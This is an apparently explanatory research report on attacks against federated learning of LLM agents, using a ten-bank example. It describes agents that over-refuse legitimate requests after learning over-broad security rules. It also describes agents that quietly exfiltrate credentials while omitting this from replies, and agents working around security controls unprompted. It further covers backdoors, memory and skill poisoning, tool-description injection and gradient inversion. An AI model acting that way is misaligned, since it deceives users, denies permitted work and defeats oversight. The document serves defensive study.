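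Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested backdoor attacks on image classification and word prediction. One attacker in one round could bring the shared model to 100 per cent accuracy on the backdoor task. An attacker controlling fewer than 1 per cent of the participants could then stop the model from unlearning the backdoor, without reducing its accuracy on ordinary inputs. The researchers also trained malicious models to look normal to a detector while keeping the backdoor.

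*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) describes model replacement as effective but less realistic in practice. It compares this attack with a slower method, in which malicious members submit backdoored updates over several rounds and need no unusual control over the training. A lone attacker using the slower method needs more poisoned data, which makes detection easier, and later rounds may gradually overwrite the backdoor.

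### When the poisoned model can act

A backdoored image classifier that labels every purple car as a bird does no harm until someone relies on the label. An agent's output, however, can be a tool call, which runs as soon as the model produces it, under the credentials of the organisation that operates the agent. If the call freezes an account or sends a file, correcting the model later won't reverse it.

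*BadAgent* (2024), an early demonstration of backdoors in agents, used two kinds of trigger. An active trigger is text the attacker types to the agent, while a passive trigger appears in the agent's environment, such as on a web page it visits. A phrase in an applicant's file would be a passive trigger for Bank 9's agent, so Bank 3 could activate the backdoor just by having somebody apply for an account.

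The experiments covered three agents with 6 to 13 billion weights, which worked on operating-system tasks, web navigation and online shopping. After training on at most 500 poisoned examples, the agents performed the hidden action in over 85 per cent of triggered trials. Clean inputs did not set it off. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that these examples, though few, made up half of the task data in the main experiments.

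Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) showed in *SilentCall* that newer models are vulnerable to a less noticeable attack, triggered by the date. They generated about 9,000 software-engineering conversations and made two versions of each. In the clean version, the system date is before 2026 and the agent does what the user asked. In the poisoned version, the date is in 2026 and the agent also makes one call that sends the user's credentials to the attacker. The agent's reply to the user is the same in both.

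Pallakonda and colleagues trained two open Qwen3 models on this material, one with 4 billion weights and one with 8 billion. In 1,000 triggered test conversations per model version, the poisoned models made the hidden call in 99.6 to 99.9 per cent of cases. Without the trigger, they made it in at most 0.6 per cent. Their replies in these tests never mentioned the upload. The original models, when shown the same call and its result, mentioned it in over 90 per cent of their answers, so the training taught the poisoned models to leave it out.

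The poisoned versions of the larger model also scored almost the same as the original on average across 18 standard benchmarks. A bank that tested such a model before the trigger date would see good results and no misbehaviour. Checking each call before it runs works better, and a monitor that did this caught this particular call every time.

Pallakonda and colleagues then trained the smaller model 161 times with different amounts of poisoned and clean data. They counted a backdoor as installed if it fired in at least 90 per cent of triggered conversations. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that level, even when those examples made up almost half of the data. Backdoors were commonly installed with about 1,000 or more.

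Adding clean data did not prevent the backdoor from being installed, but it helped to keep it hidden. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, the backdoor activated on at most 2 per cent of ordinary requests in 31 of 36 backdoored models, compared with 7 of 27 when they did. Training loss was not a reliable sign of whether the attack had worked, since four runs with nearly identical losses had attack success rates ranging from 23 to 99.7 per cent.

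If the same rule held in a federation, nine honest banks could not protect themselves just by having more data than Bank 3. But *SilentCall* trained each model in one place on all the examples together, whereas in a federation nine of the ten banks would train without poisoned examples, and their updates would dilute Bank 3's. Bank 3 could use model replacement to overcome this dilution, by training X privately on any mixture of examples it liked and then enlarging the difference between X and the shared model. Whether a hidden tool call would survive that step in a large language model has yet to be tested.

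A backdoor can also turn influence over an agent into access to data. Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, trained agents to react to certain topics or meanings in a conversation. A triggered agent calls its memory tool to fetch stored information about the user, then sends it out in a search request that looks ordinary. The attacker controls the server that answers the search, and can use the answers to steer the conversation towards further disclosures. This experiment was not federated either, but the attack would suit a malicious member well, because most agents need to read records and run searches for legitimate work.

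An account freeze is harder to plant than the extra call in *SilentCall*, which was a shell command (a text instruction to the operating system) like those already in the training conversations. Bank 3's agent has no tool for freezing accounts, so Bank 3 may not know what a valid request looks like at Bank 9. It would learn this from a common tool interface or an exchange of tool descriptions. The freeze would also fail if Bank 9 used different names for its tools and retrained the model to use them.

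Results also depend on the model. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, repeated representative attacks under common conditions. Attacks that edit weights directly had worked on earlier models but lost much of their effect on modern open ones. Another attack poisons a model in one language so that the backdoor also works in others. It had reportedly worked almost perfectly on larger models, but it failed completely on models with 1 to 4 billion weights. A high success rate on one agent is therefore weak evidence that an attack will work on the model a federation uses.

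### An aggregator that alters the result

A malicious aggregator can act after the averaging, so it doesn't have to outweigh the honest members. In *When the Aggregator Cheats*, Zhu, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested this in simulated federations that trained models to answer medical, mental-health and legal questions. The aggregator tried to make the model recommend a particular business, such as a clinic, whenever a question contained a chosen phrase.

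In this attack, the aggregator sets the training configuration, stores the members' updates and can process the combined model. It knows the general subject but has no access to the members' data. It waits until the last round to add a backdoor, since honest training would probably weaken one added earlier. It then trains the finished model on its own mixture of clean and poisoned examples and sends the result to the members.

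Suitable examples are hard to obtain. Zhu and colleagues compared several sources for these examples in a federation of four members, using a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. Another language model graded the answers from 0 to 10.

| Examples used for poisoning | Attack success rate | Score on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| none (honest model) | – | 7.69 |
| invented by a language model | 93% | 4.67 |
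| from a different public medical dataset | 32% | 5.75 |
| from the members' own data | 95% | 7.47 |
| reconstructed from the members' updates | 95% | 7.41 |

Invented examples were enough to install the backdoor, but they damaged the model so badly that members would probably notice. Examples resembling the members' data left the model's ordinary answers almost as good as before. To make these examples, the aggregator recovered some of the words in the training data from the updates and had a commercial language model write plausible questions and answers around them. It did this for a fifth of the updates. In further tests on two datasets, a twentieth of the updates was enough for success rates of 90 to 100 per cent.

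Zhu and colleagues summarise their results as nearly 100 per cent success, but some of the detailed figures are lower. When members trained all the weights of the 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model, the rate was about 75 to 78 per cent on mental-health and legal questions. When they trained rank-512 adapters for Llama, the rates were 72 and 75 per cent. The main adapter experiments used ranks of 512 and 1,024 because smaller adapters were hard to train in this set-up. The rank-8 adapter in the earlier example is 64 to 128 times smaller, so the figure of nearly 100 per cent may not apply to it.

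Secure aggregation offered almost no protection, and the attack succeeded 98 to 100 per cent of the time. Secure aggregation hides the individual updates, but the combined update still revealed enough about the data, and the aggregator could still change the model afterwards. Adding noise to the updates did not stop the attack either. With the most noise that still allowed stable training, the attack succeeded 95 to 100 per cent of the time, and the honest model's score fell by about half.

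The members could notice a change because the final update was 2.4 to 2.9 times as large as an average earlier one, although an attacker who expected this check could keep it smaller. Further training on clean local data was a better defence. With five questions in each training step, the attack success rate fell from 95 per cent to 80 per cent after 20 steps, 42 per cent after 40 and 8 per cent after 100.

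In *BadAgent*, by contrast, the hidden actions generally still succeeded in over 90 per cent of trials after clean training. Zhu and colleagues attribute the weakening in their experiment to the trigger, an ordinary phrase that the model associates less and less with the advertisement as it learns from normal conversations. The two experiments also differ in their models, tasks and amount of training, so neither shows whether Bank 9's local adaptation would remove a hidden account freeze.

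The members in this study asked the aggregator to combine their updates, and it used that position to decide what their models recommend, without attacking anyone's computer. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious operator often has easier methods, such as editing the model directly or changing the instructions it receives in use. Their reconstruction method matters most when the operator wants the poisoned model to pass for one trained honestly.

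### Weakening safety training

An attacker can also make a shared model less cautious in general, instead of adding one hidden action. Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and a bank may rely on this when it instructs its agent not to disclose other customers' details. If a member weakens the refusals, anyone who talks to the agent can exploit this without a trigger.

*Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (2024) demonstrated such an attack on instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of requests and suitable answers. The malicious members replace their data with examples of unsafe answers, which a program can generate without human effort, but otherwise train as agreed. The aggregator has difficulty telling their updates from honest ones because only the training data differs.

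In the proposed defence, the aggregator generates examples of safe behaviour and trains the combined model on them before releasing it, without trying to identify the attacker. This repaired the damage in the experiments. However, members must let the aggregator alter the model with data it chooses, which is the same power that the aggregator misused in the study by Zhu and colleagues. A federation that permits the repair therefore needs a way to check what the aggregator trained on.

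Later training may also undo the repair. Li and colleagues found that training only on harmless examples can weaken the safety behaviour of models already trained to follow instructions. They did not describe these tests as federated, but every bank in the example trains the shared model further to suit its own tools, so Bank 9 could undo the aggregator's repair without noticing.

The same finding makes an attack harder to prove. If refusals become rarer after a round, Bank 3 may have submitted unsafe examples, or ten honest banks may have taught the model to be helpful with routine identity checks. Li and colleagues also found that a defence designed for one stage of training rarely worked against attacks from another, so safety training at the end cannot replace checks on what enters the model earlier.

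### How much participation is realistic?

Many attack experiments give the attacker more opportunities than a real federation would. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, tested well-known attacks under conditions that restrict the attacker more. Their simulated federation has 100 members, and the coordinator picks 10 at random for each round. Between 1 and 10 per cent of the members are malicious. The members have different data, computers and connections, so some train less or fail to deliver their updates.

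They argue that earlier work assumed far too much. An attacker would have to compromise 71 of the 100 members to have a 99 per cent chance of controlling at least four of the ten selected. Each member has a one-in-ten chance of being selected in any round, so its chance of being selected in all five of five given rounds is 0.1⁵, or 0.001 per cent.

Chen and colleagues also rule out enlarged updates. They found that enlarging an update can noticeably reduce accuracy on ordinary tasks, which would expose the attacker. More than half of the industrial platforms they reviewed do not use secure aggregation, so an aggregator could often see an unusually large update. This second argument does not apply to federations that hide individual updates, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues had already warned that secure aggregation makes model replacement easier.

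Under idealised conditions, several attacks succeeded almost every time on many of the datasets. Under the tighter ones, the results varied widely:

- On hospital records, model replacement became much weaker. So did an attack that divides the trigger among several members, and one that hides the backdoor in weights that honest training rarely changes. An attack that uses rare, unusual inputs remained effective.
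- On shopping records, model replacement largely failed. The divided trigger worked well at one proportion of attackers, but the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed at the same point.
- On a set of photographs and two collections of text, several attacks still had high success rates.

The weak performance of model replacement is unsurprising, because the attack depends on enlarging the update. Chen and colleagues do not state the scaling coefficients they used, so it is unclear how much of the original attack remained. Their text models were also far smaller than those that run agents. Even so, the attacks held up better on text than on tables of records, and agents work mainly with text.

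Their assumptions suit a federation of many phones better than one of ten banks. One malicious bank makes up 10 per cent of the members, the upper end of the range they consider realistic. It joined legitimately, so it doesn't have to break into anyone's devices. If all ten banks take part in every round, it can attack each time. If the coordinator draws five at random each round, the chance that Bank 3 takes part in all of five given rounds is 1/32, or about 3 per cent. That is about 3,000 times the figure for the larger federation. Banks are also less likely than phones to drop out because of a slow processor or a poor connection.

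The two research groups also measure success differently. Bagdasaryan and colleagues count an attack as successful if the backdoor works well for at least one round. Chen and colleagues average the attack success rate over the last tenth of training and report how much it fluctuates, along with accuracy on ordinary tasks. Their method is better at showing whether a backdoor lasts.

For agents, the right measure of a backdoor depends on when members install the model. If the ten banks install only the final version, a backdoor that appears in round 40 and disappears by round 60 does no harm. If they install every version, Bank 9's agent could freeze accounts throughout those twenty rounds.

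## Can shared memories, tool descriptions and skills pass on unauthorised behaviour?

A backdoor in shared weights has to survive averaging, and Bank 3 needs examples and computing power to make one. Written lessons, tool descriptions and skills avoid both obstacles. Bank 3 can write a sentence in a minute, and if the coordinator keeps it, all ten agents may read it in full. But people can read text, so a reviewer is more likely to notice a bad instruction in a lesson than in a table of weights. The risk depends heavily on whether anyone can still tell where the text came from when Bank 9's agent acts on it.

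### From a forged letter to another bank's memory

Yang and colleagues describe four stages through which one agent's experience can improve another agent. A member abstracts an item from its records and protects it, the coordinator combines it with other members' items, and the receiving member adapts its agent. Suppose a company applies for an account at Bank 2 and encloses a letter falsely claiming that businesses certified by a certain notary need no registry lookup. The claim could then pass through these stages as follows.

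1. Bank 2's agent accepts the claim, skips the lookup and passes the application. Nobody notices, so the bank records a success.
2. The agent distils a lesson from its successful cases: skip the registry lookup for businesses with a notary's certificate.
3. Bank 2 removes names and other identifiers from the lesson. Under a rule that Yang and colleagues propose, it shares the lesson only if a minimum number of its cases fit the pattern.
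4. The coordinator's language model groups the lesson with similar ones, rewrites them as one item and ranks it, for instance by how many members support it.
5. Bank 9's agent retrieves the item when a similar application arrives and reads it alongside its own instructions.

The claim starts as a stranger's assertion. After step 2 it looks like Bank 2's experience, after step 4 it looks like the federation's advice, and after step 5 it is part of Bank 9's own memory. It becomes more trusted at each stage, although nobody has checked it. Removing identifiers protects the applicant's privacy but also deletes the notary's name, which was the best clue to the lesson's origin. Requiring a minimum number of cases offers little protection against a dishonest member, because each member counts its own cases.

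Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, calls this loss of origin "laundering" and identifies three ways it can happen. An agent may rewrite outside content in its own words, a trusted tool may return content an attacker supplied, or an attacker may plant several versions of a claim that seem to confirm one another. Louck studied single agents, but a federation creates more opportunities for the first and third, because members and the coordinator both rewrite what they receive and a ranking by support favours repeated claims. If the forger sends the letter to Banks 2, 5 and 7, three honest banks will support the lesson.

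### Tool descriptions as instructions

An agent chooses its tools by reading descriptions of what each one does, when to use it and what information to supply. A bank can ask its agent to treat a remembered fact with caution, but the agent can hardly use a tool without following its description. Suppose Bank 3 adds an instruction to the shared description of the registry search, requiring every query to include the applicant's full file. The other banks' agents may then send whole files to the registry. Each agent has permission to read the file and to query the registry, so no access check fails, and the agent is again a confused deputy.

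The coordinator's method of merging descriptions determines how much of Bank 3's wording reaches the other banks. In one system that Yang and colleagues review, the server joins the members' texts and agents retrieve passages from the result. Another system splits the knowledge into typed fields, checks them against a fixed format and merges them field by field. This check can reject a sentence in a field meant for a number, but it has to allow sentences in a field for usage advice.

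Members can also share how often they called a tool and how often the call succeeded. The coordinator divides total successes by total calls to estimate the tool's reliability. If nine banks each report 100 calls and 50 successes, the estimate is 50 per cent. If a tenth, Bank 3, then reports 9,100 calls, all successful, the estimate rises to 95.5 per cent (9,550/10,000). Secure aggregation would hide the individual reports, so nobody else would see that Bank 3 had supplied 91 per cent of the calls. A cap on the calls each member may report would limit the distortion.

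Yang and colleagues did not test attacks on shared tool descriptions. The threats they cite come from research on malicious tool providers for the Model Context Protocol, a standard interface between agents and tools. The experiments on memory and skills give a better idea of how often agents act on planted text.

### How often agents store and follow planted text

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, tested two agent systems, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running the open model GPT-OSS-120B. The attacker could plant content in material the agent handled, such as web pages, emails and files, but could not access the memory directly or speak as the user. After each of 3,240 test cases, another language model checked whether the planted instruction had entered the agent's memory. If it had, the researchers opened a new session with a related request and checked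 whether the agent followed the instruction.

Text can enter an agent's memory in four ways. The agent may follow an explicit order to remember something, save whatever seems useful under a standing policy, condense a long conversation into a summary, or write up a completed task as a reusable skill. In the last three, the agent selects what to keep, so an attacker does not need to order it to save anything.

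| Planted content | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: followed once stored | Hermes: stored | Hermes: followed once stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| an explicit order to remember something | 18% | 44% | 43% | 86% |
| an order that takes effect when the user agrees to something | 68% | 14% | 76% | 93% |
| a claim repeated until a summary includes it | 45% | 11% | 85% | 70% |
| a false fact that looks useful | 8% | 6% | 65% | 42% |
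| an invented record of a past success | 32% | 12% | 73% | 35% |
| an extra step in a task that becomes a skill | – | – | 58% | 62% |

Multiplying the two rates for each kind of attack and averaging the results gives a success rate for the whole chain of about 43 per cent on Hermes and 5 per cent on OpenClaw, which has no channel for turning tasks into skills. Both systems ran the same model, so the gap comes from their design. Hermes saves information more readily and loads its memory into the agent's standing instructions at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw's agent has to search for an entry. Bank 9 can therefore reduce its risk by keeping shared lessons in a store that its agents have to search.

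Hermes revises skills after use, which creates a further risk. If a skill with a harmful step runs without an error, Hermes treats the step as validated and builds later versions of the skill around it.

The figures depend on a single model. In the email, chat and web tasks, the planted text arrived in a labelled block beside the user's request instead of through a working tool. Dash and colleagues also excluded memory shared by several users, so their tests did not include any transfer between organisations.

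*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) comes closer to testing an attack across organisations. The attacker, who may be a colleague, supplier, business partner or stranger, emails someone whose agent monitors the inbox. In one example, the email gives a false new address for a colleague. The agent stores it, and when the user later asks it to write to the colleague, the message goes to the attacker. Across five agent systems and four models, the planted content entered memory about 98 per cent of the time and affected later behaviour about 60 per cent of the time. Content can therefore enter an organisation through ordinary correspondence, as the forged letter did at Bank 2. The study did not test whether it could then spread to other organisations through shared lessons.

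### Poison that survives selection and rewriting

Many memory systems extract a few facts from a conversation and rewrite them before storage, which can accidentally break an attack. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, measured this with an older attack that pairs a trigger with a harmful statement. The attack succeeded in 72 per cent of triggered queries against a personal assistant that stored text unchanged, but in 2 per cent when the assistant used Mem0, a system that extracts and rewrites. Mem0 had often dropped the trigger, reworded it or stored it separately from the statement.

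Wang and colleagues designed their attack to survive this process. They join the trigger and the harmful content in one coherent statement, so that the system is more likely to keep them together. The trigger resembles a proper name, which rewriting usually preserves. The attacker also chooses it so that a search by meaning finds the poisoned entry for queries containing the trigger and seldom for others. Choosing the trigger requires a language model that measures similarity of meaning, but the attacker can use a freely available one and doesn't need the victim's.

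The test agents gave personal, medical and financial help and used three memory systems. Each memory held 2,000 ordinary entries and usually one poisoned entry. Triggered queries produced the attacker's result in 77 to 95 per cent of cases, depending on the agent and the memory system. When Wang and colleagues tested an agent with seven different language models, the rate ranged from 82 to 95 per cent. The personal assistant with Mem0 answered 96 per cent of ordinary questions correctly when its memory was poisoned and 93 per cent when it was not, so its accuracy on those questions would not have revealed the attack.

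In one of their scenarios, which resembles a federation, a workplace assistant collects facts from a shared chat channel, and one participant's message later affects the answers others receive. However, the main experiments tested individual agents, and no second organisation took part. In the ten-bank example, the coordinator would rewrite the poisoned statement a second time and perhaps merge it with other banks' lessons, so an attack that survives the first rewriting may not survive the second.

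### Bad skills from good work

*SkillPoison* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that skills can pass on unauthorised behaviour even if the banks share only those that come from verified successes. The attack takes a behaviour that is correct only in particular circumstances and collects successful cases in which it helped. It then encourages the agent to learn a general skill that leaves out those circumstances. For example, a bank might properly waive a document check for customers it verified last week, but a skill learned from many such cases could waive the check for everybody.

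Cruder attacks, which place the unwanted behaviour openly in the agent's experience, often fail. Zhang and colleagues first tried two existing methods of this kind. Of 36 attempts, the skill-learning systems rejected 24 and kept only part of the behaviour in 9, while the other 3 produced the complete behaviour.

In *SkillPoison*, the attacker can choose up to 15 successful experiences and attach explanations to them, but cannot alter the work, the results or the verification. Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on two skill-learning systems running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, using three kinds of task: judging whether one sentence follows from another, recognising paraphrases and writing data-analysis code. Attack success ranged from 18 to 96 per cent. Accuracy on the first task fell from 94 to 24 per cent in one system, and accuracy on paraphrases fell from 79 to 4 per cent in the other.

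Genuine successes alone did not cause this damage. In the first system, agents that learned from successes without the attack kept their 94 per cent accuracy. When the researchers removed either the attached explanations or the deliberate selection across kinds of task, accuracy returned to 96 per cent. A single organisation could discard the explanations and examine the original records. A federation's coordinator cannot examine the records, because they stay with the members, so it has to rely on Bank 3's account of which cases succeeded and why.

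The harm measured in the study was wrong answers. No agent misused a permission, and each skill stayed within one experimental system. The study therefore shows how a skill can lose a condition, but not that the altered skill will breach another organisation's access rules.

### When agents learn to refuse too much

A federation might also share security rules that its agents have learned from attacks. Noor and Jiang (2026), in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, studied a defence that reviews an agent's work, identifies harmful episodes and writes rules to prevent similar ones. In a test using a simulated workplace chat, the agent followed a hidden instruction to add an outsider to a private channel. The defence correctly identified the harm but wrote a rule that treated membership changes in general as suspicious.

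Before this episode, the agent completed all 50 legitimate requests to add or invite people across ten runs. Afterwards it completed 18. In a second set of ten runs, it completed 52 per cent. Its performance on unrelated tasks did not drop, and the original type of attack failed in all 60 trials, so an ordinary security test would have indicated that the defence was working.

The attacker gained no new permission here, and five other attacks, which tried to weaken the defence or corrupt its judgments, all failed. But the attacker still switched off part of an organisation's service without having any authority over it. Bank 3 would have a similar power if it could spread a rule that made other banks' agents refuse to open accounts for its competitors' customers.

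DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 resisted the hidden instruction, so the defence had no harmful episode to learn from. Sharing rules could remove this protection, because a rule learned by one susceptible agent might reach agents that would have resisted the attack. This is an inference, since Noor and Jiang tested one defended agent at a time and did not test exchange between organisations. They also found that, even without an attack, the defence sometimes mistook legitimate but sensitive work for harm and wrote restrictive rules.

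One of the remedies tests a new rule on eight legitimate requests of the same kind before saving it. It also checks whether the rule depends on who made the request. In the evaluation, the defence produced 25 candidate rules. Fifteen already had a suitable limit, the remedy narrowed nine, and one remained too broad. The remedy reduced the refusals but did not end them.

### Escalation without an attacker

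Rules and procedures that were appropriate where an agent learned them can also be dangerous elsewhere. Suppose Bank 8's managers let its agent freeze an account as soon as two identity documents conflict. The agent writes this up as a skill: compare the documents, freeze the account if they differ, then contact the customer. Bank 9's agent can also freeze accounts, but Bank 9 requires a clerk to approve each freeze. If Bank 9's account system checks only the agent's login, the agent can follow the shared skill and freeze an account without the clerk's approval.

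Nobody in this example is malicious, and the skill works exactly as it did at Bank 8. The difficulty is that Bank 8's authority to freeze immediately was a fact about Bank 8, and its agent had no reason to mention it. Yang and colleagues list three conditions that favour a transfer. The two members' tasks should be related, the item should be new to the receiver, and the receiver should have the concepts and tools that the item uses. The freezing skill meets all three at Bank 9. The banks would need a fourth condition,

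actions(z) ⊆ allowed(k, task)

where z is the shared item and k the receiving bank. Every action in the item would have to be one that the bank allows for that task.

This account of escalation is an inference from how skills are shared. *SkillPoison* supports part of it by showing that learning can drop the conditions under which a behaviour was correct, but its tasks involved no permissions. A method that Yang and colleagues review might catch some cases. It labels each learned rule as shared, specific to a group, private or unresolved, according to the evidence for and against it. But a freeze that succeeds at both banks looks like evidence for the rule, even if one bank forbids the freeze.

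At Bank 4 the skill would fail because the account system does not allow the agent to freeze accounts. But an agent that has learned to treat the freeze as necessary may look for another way to achieve it. Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, reported in 2026 that agents on routine tasks sometimes worked around security controls without being instructed to.

### Recording where a memory came from

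Filters that search for suspicious text give incomplete protection. Dash and colleagues tested four filters built to detect hidden instructions. The best caught 68 per cent of the poisoned inputs and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of harmless ones. It caught 84 per cent of attacks with recognisable signs, such as an order to remember something, but only about 43 per cent of those that resembled ordinary facts or experience. Adapting it to memory poisoning didn't improve the result. Torres and colleagues report more success from combining a stricter policy on what the agent may save with a second check when it retrieves a memory.

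Dash and colleagues recommend recording the source of every memory and keeping outside content separate from the user's instructions. The source record helps only if it is kept when the memory is rewritten. It must also be stored separately from the memory's text, or an attacker could write "approved by head office" in a forged letter and have the agent store the phrase as evidence of approval.

Louck's design therefore labels each item by the channel it arrived through, whatever the text contains. Only information from the user or from authenticated, trusted tools can authorise consequential actions such as payments, settings changes or data transfers. The agent's own notes may inform its answers but, like outside content, cannot authorise these actions. The agent's summary of an outside document keeps the document's low label, and the output of a trusted tool that received untrusted input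 is also given a low label.

This resembles the integrity rule in MITRE's report, under which a program loses authority by reading something less trustworthy. Louck adds two ways to restore that authority. At least two independent trusted sources can confirm the relevant detail, or the user can approve the specific action. The approval works once, for one tool, value and amount, so an attacker cannot reuse it for another payment.

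Louck tested the design with a model checker, a program that explores every possible sequence of steps in a simplified system. The simplified system had three memory slots and at most two sessions. In all 3,270 reachable states, untrusted content never caused a consequential action without one of the two forms of approval. When the system instead judged memories by their content or by records of derivation that rewriting could break, the checker found a successful attack that stored untrusted content, paraphrased it and then acted on it.

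To extend the result beyond three slots, Louck stated a safety condition and used the program to confirm that no single step can break it. Louck's argument that this holds for any number of memories and sessions has no machine-checked proof. In tests with eight language models, laundering attacks succeeded against existing defences in up to 68 per cent of cases, but never against Louck's defence.

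The guarantee depends on correct labels. If an attacker takes over a trusted tool, the system will label its output as trusted, although the requirement for two sources limits the damage. The guarantee also covers only consequential actions, so untrusted memories may still distort an agent's answers. Louck excludes memory that several agents share, which matters most to the banks.

The ten banks could still use the same principle. Bank 9 would label every shared lesson as outside content, even if it carries the coordinator's valid signature. The agent could use the lesson to help it read documents, but a clerk would have to approve each account freeze that the lesson prompted. Confirmation by two other banks would count only if they had reached the conclusion independently, not if all three had received the same forged letter. Bank 9 would also have to recognise when a lesson influenced a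 decision, which is fairly easy if a memory supplies a payee's name, but harder if it only makes the agent more suspicious of certain documents.

### What the acceptance gate can certify

The gate that Yang and colleagues propose tests usefulness instead of origin. It accepts a shared item only if the measured gain is at least twice the error bound e. For 5 items, 200 test tasks and a 5 per cent chance that the guarantee fails, the bound is

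e = √( (6 ln 2 + ln 20) / 400 ) ≈ 0.134

An item must therefore raise measured performance by about 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The bound is large because five decisions to accept or reject can produce 2⁵, or 32, different agents, and the guarantee has to cover them all. The factor of two is needed because the old agent's score could be too high by e while the new agent's is too low by e, or the reverse. If every estimate is within e of the true value, an accepted item cannot have made the agent worse on average.

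If Bank 9's agent already scores 0.75, even a perfect item could raise the score by only 0.25, so the gate would reject all items, even useful ones. With five items, lowering the required gain to 0.05 would take about 5,700 test tasks. Testing all five items as one batch would lower the required gain to about 0.21 with the original 200 tasks, but a harmful item could then pass along with four useful ones.

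The gate would probably reject a skill that ruins general accuracy, as the one in *SkillPoison* did. It would also detect an over-cautious security rule if enough of the test tasks required the action it blocks. But the gate can miss a triggered attack. Suppose Bank 3 offers a skill that raises Bank 9's score from 0.50 to 0.80 and also freezes an account whenever a file contains a phrase Bank 3 invented. None of the 200 test files contains the phrase, so the gate measures a gain of 0.30 and accepts the skill.

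The mathematical guarantee would still hold, because it concerns average performance on Bank 9's usual tasks, but the attacker can choose which files to send once the skill is in use.

Bank 9 could add a separate test that rejects an item after a single forbidden action, however useful the item is otherwise. To be 95 per cent confident that such actions occur in fewer than one ordinary case in 10,000, the bank would need about 30,000 test cases without a violation. Even then, the test would not show whether a phrase that only Bank 3 knows could trigger a forbidden action.

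## Can members, coordinators or users reach data they were never granted?

Somebody can gain access to another bank's data even when no one has poisoned the weights or lessons and every agent behaves as intended. The aggregator may be able to reconstruct training records from the updates it receives. Anyone who can query the finished model can test what it has learned. And a user can work out a secret from several agents' answers, even if the rules permit each answer.

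### Reconstructing records from an update

Training adjusts a model's weights using gradients, which measure how much the model's error on some examples would change if each weight changed slightly. Because a gradient depends on the examples, it can reveal them.

Suppose a small model computes z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b from a record with x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 7. If the error changes half as fast as z, the gradient is 0.5 × 4 = 2 for w₁, 0.5 × 7 = 3.5 for w₂ and 0.5 for b. Anyone who sees these three numbers can divide the first two by the third to recover 4 and 7. Researchers call recovering data from gradients gradient inversion.

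Larger batches usually make the attack harder, because the records' gradients add up and the division gives only a mixture of the records. But a language model represents each token by a known list of numbers, so an attacker can try every token in the vocabulary to see which ones fit the gradient.

Members send far fewer numbers when they train adapters, which seemed to reduce the danger. *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) explains that an earlier attack, DAGER, can read text from a LoRA gradient only if the batch has no more tokens than the adapter's rank. At rank 8, the limit is eight tokens, fewer than most sentences contain. Two attacks from 2026 get around this limit in different ways.

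Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models*, assume a server that follows the protocol, knows the shared model and sees one member's gradients. The adapters they attack squeeze each token's numbers through a narrow layer and expand them again, and are not LoRA adapters. The attack runs every word in the vocabulary through the model's frozen first layer and keeps the words that fit the gradient of the adapter placed there. It then builds sentences from these words, drops ungrammatical or incoherent ones, and checks the rest against the gradient of an adapter deeper in the model.

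Sami and colleagues assume a malicious server that sends members a doctored model and doctored LoRA weights, designed so that the gradient of each column of LoRA's matrix B reveals the token at one chosen position in the text. A rank-4 adapter has four columns, so the attack uses adapters in four layers to read 16 tokens.

| | Chen, Luo and colleagues | Sami and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Server's behaviour | only reads the gradient | also doctors the model and adapters |
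| Adapter | narrow-layer adapter | LoRA, rank 4 |
| Measure | overlap with the original words and word pairs | share of tokens recovered |
| Batch of 8 texts | over 99% | 98–100% |
| Batch of 32 | over 99% | 60–66% |
| Batch of 64 | 100% on Qwen2.5-7B; 100% or 0% on GPT-2 Large, depending on the dataset | 42–52% |
| Batch of 128 | same as for 64 | – |

For a batch of texts, the attack by Sami and colleagues finds which tokens occurred at each position but not which text each token came from. A list of surnames from Bank 6's cases would still be a serious leak, though less complete than whole sentences.

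Neither experiment closely matches the ten banks' setup. Chen, Luo and colleagues state that their attack does not apply directly to other kinds of adapter. The amount of data it can recover also depends on the width of the narrow layer. They give 512 as an example, whereas the banks' LoRA adapter has rank 8. The other attack does work on LoRA, but Sami and colleagues tested it on older, much smaller models that sort text into categories. Their server also does not try to keep the model useful. They argue that members may not notice, because devices often train in the background while idle. A bank that tests each model before training on it would have a better chance of noticing.

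Both studies also invert the gradient of a single batch. A bank would normally train on many batches before sending its update, so the update would mix more records together. Partial recovery can still help an attacker. In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, the aggregator needed only some of the members' words to prepare convincing poisoned examples.

### Hiding updates in a sum

Secure aggregation is meant to let the aggregator learn only the sum of the updates. In a common version, each pair of members agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One member adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it.

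Suppose Banks 1, 2 and 6 have the updates 4, 1 and 3. Banks 1 and 2 share the mask 20, Banks 1 and 6 share 7, and Banks 2 and 6 share 15. They send the following numbers:

- Bank 1 sends 4 + 20 + 7 = 31.
- Bank 2 sends 1 − 20 + 15 = −4.
- Bank 6 sends 3 − 7 − 15 = −19.

The three masked numbers add up to 8, the same total as the original updates, because each mask is added once and subtracted once. In practice, the masks come from a very large range and the numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so a single masked update looks completely random.

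If Bank 2 loses its connection after the others have applied their masks, its masks no longer cancel. Protocols therefore give members backup pieces, which enough of them can combine to rebuild the missing masks. Kale requires that one member's failure not reveal another's update, but warns that individual updates can be exposed if too many members drop out or collude with the aggregator.

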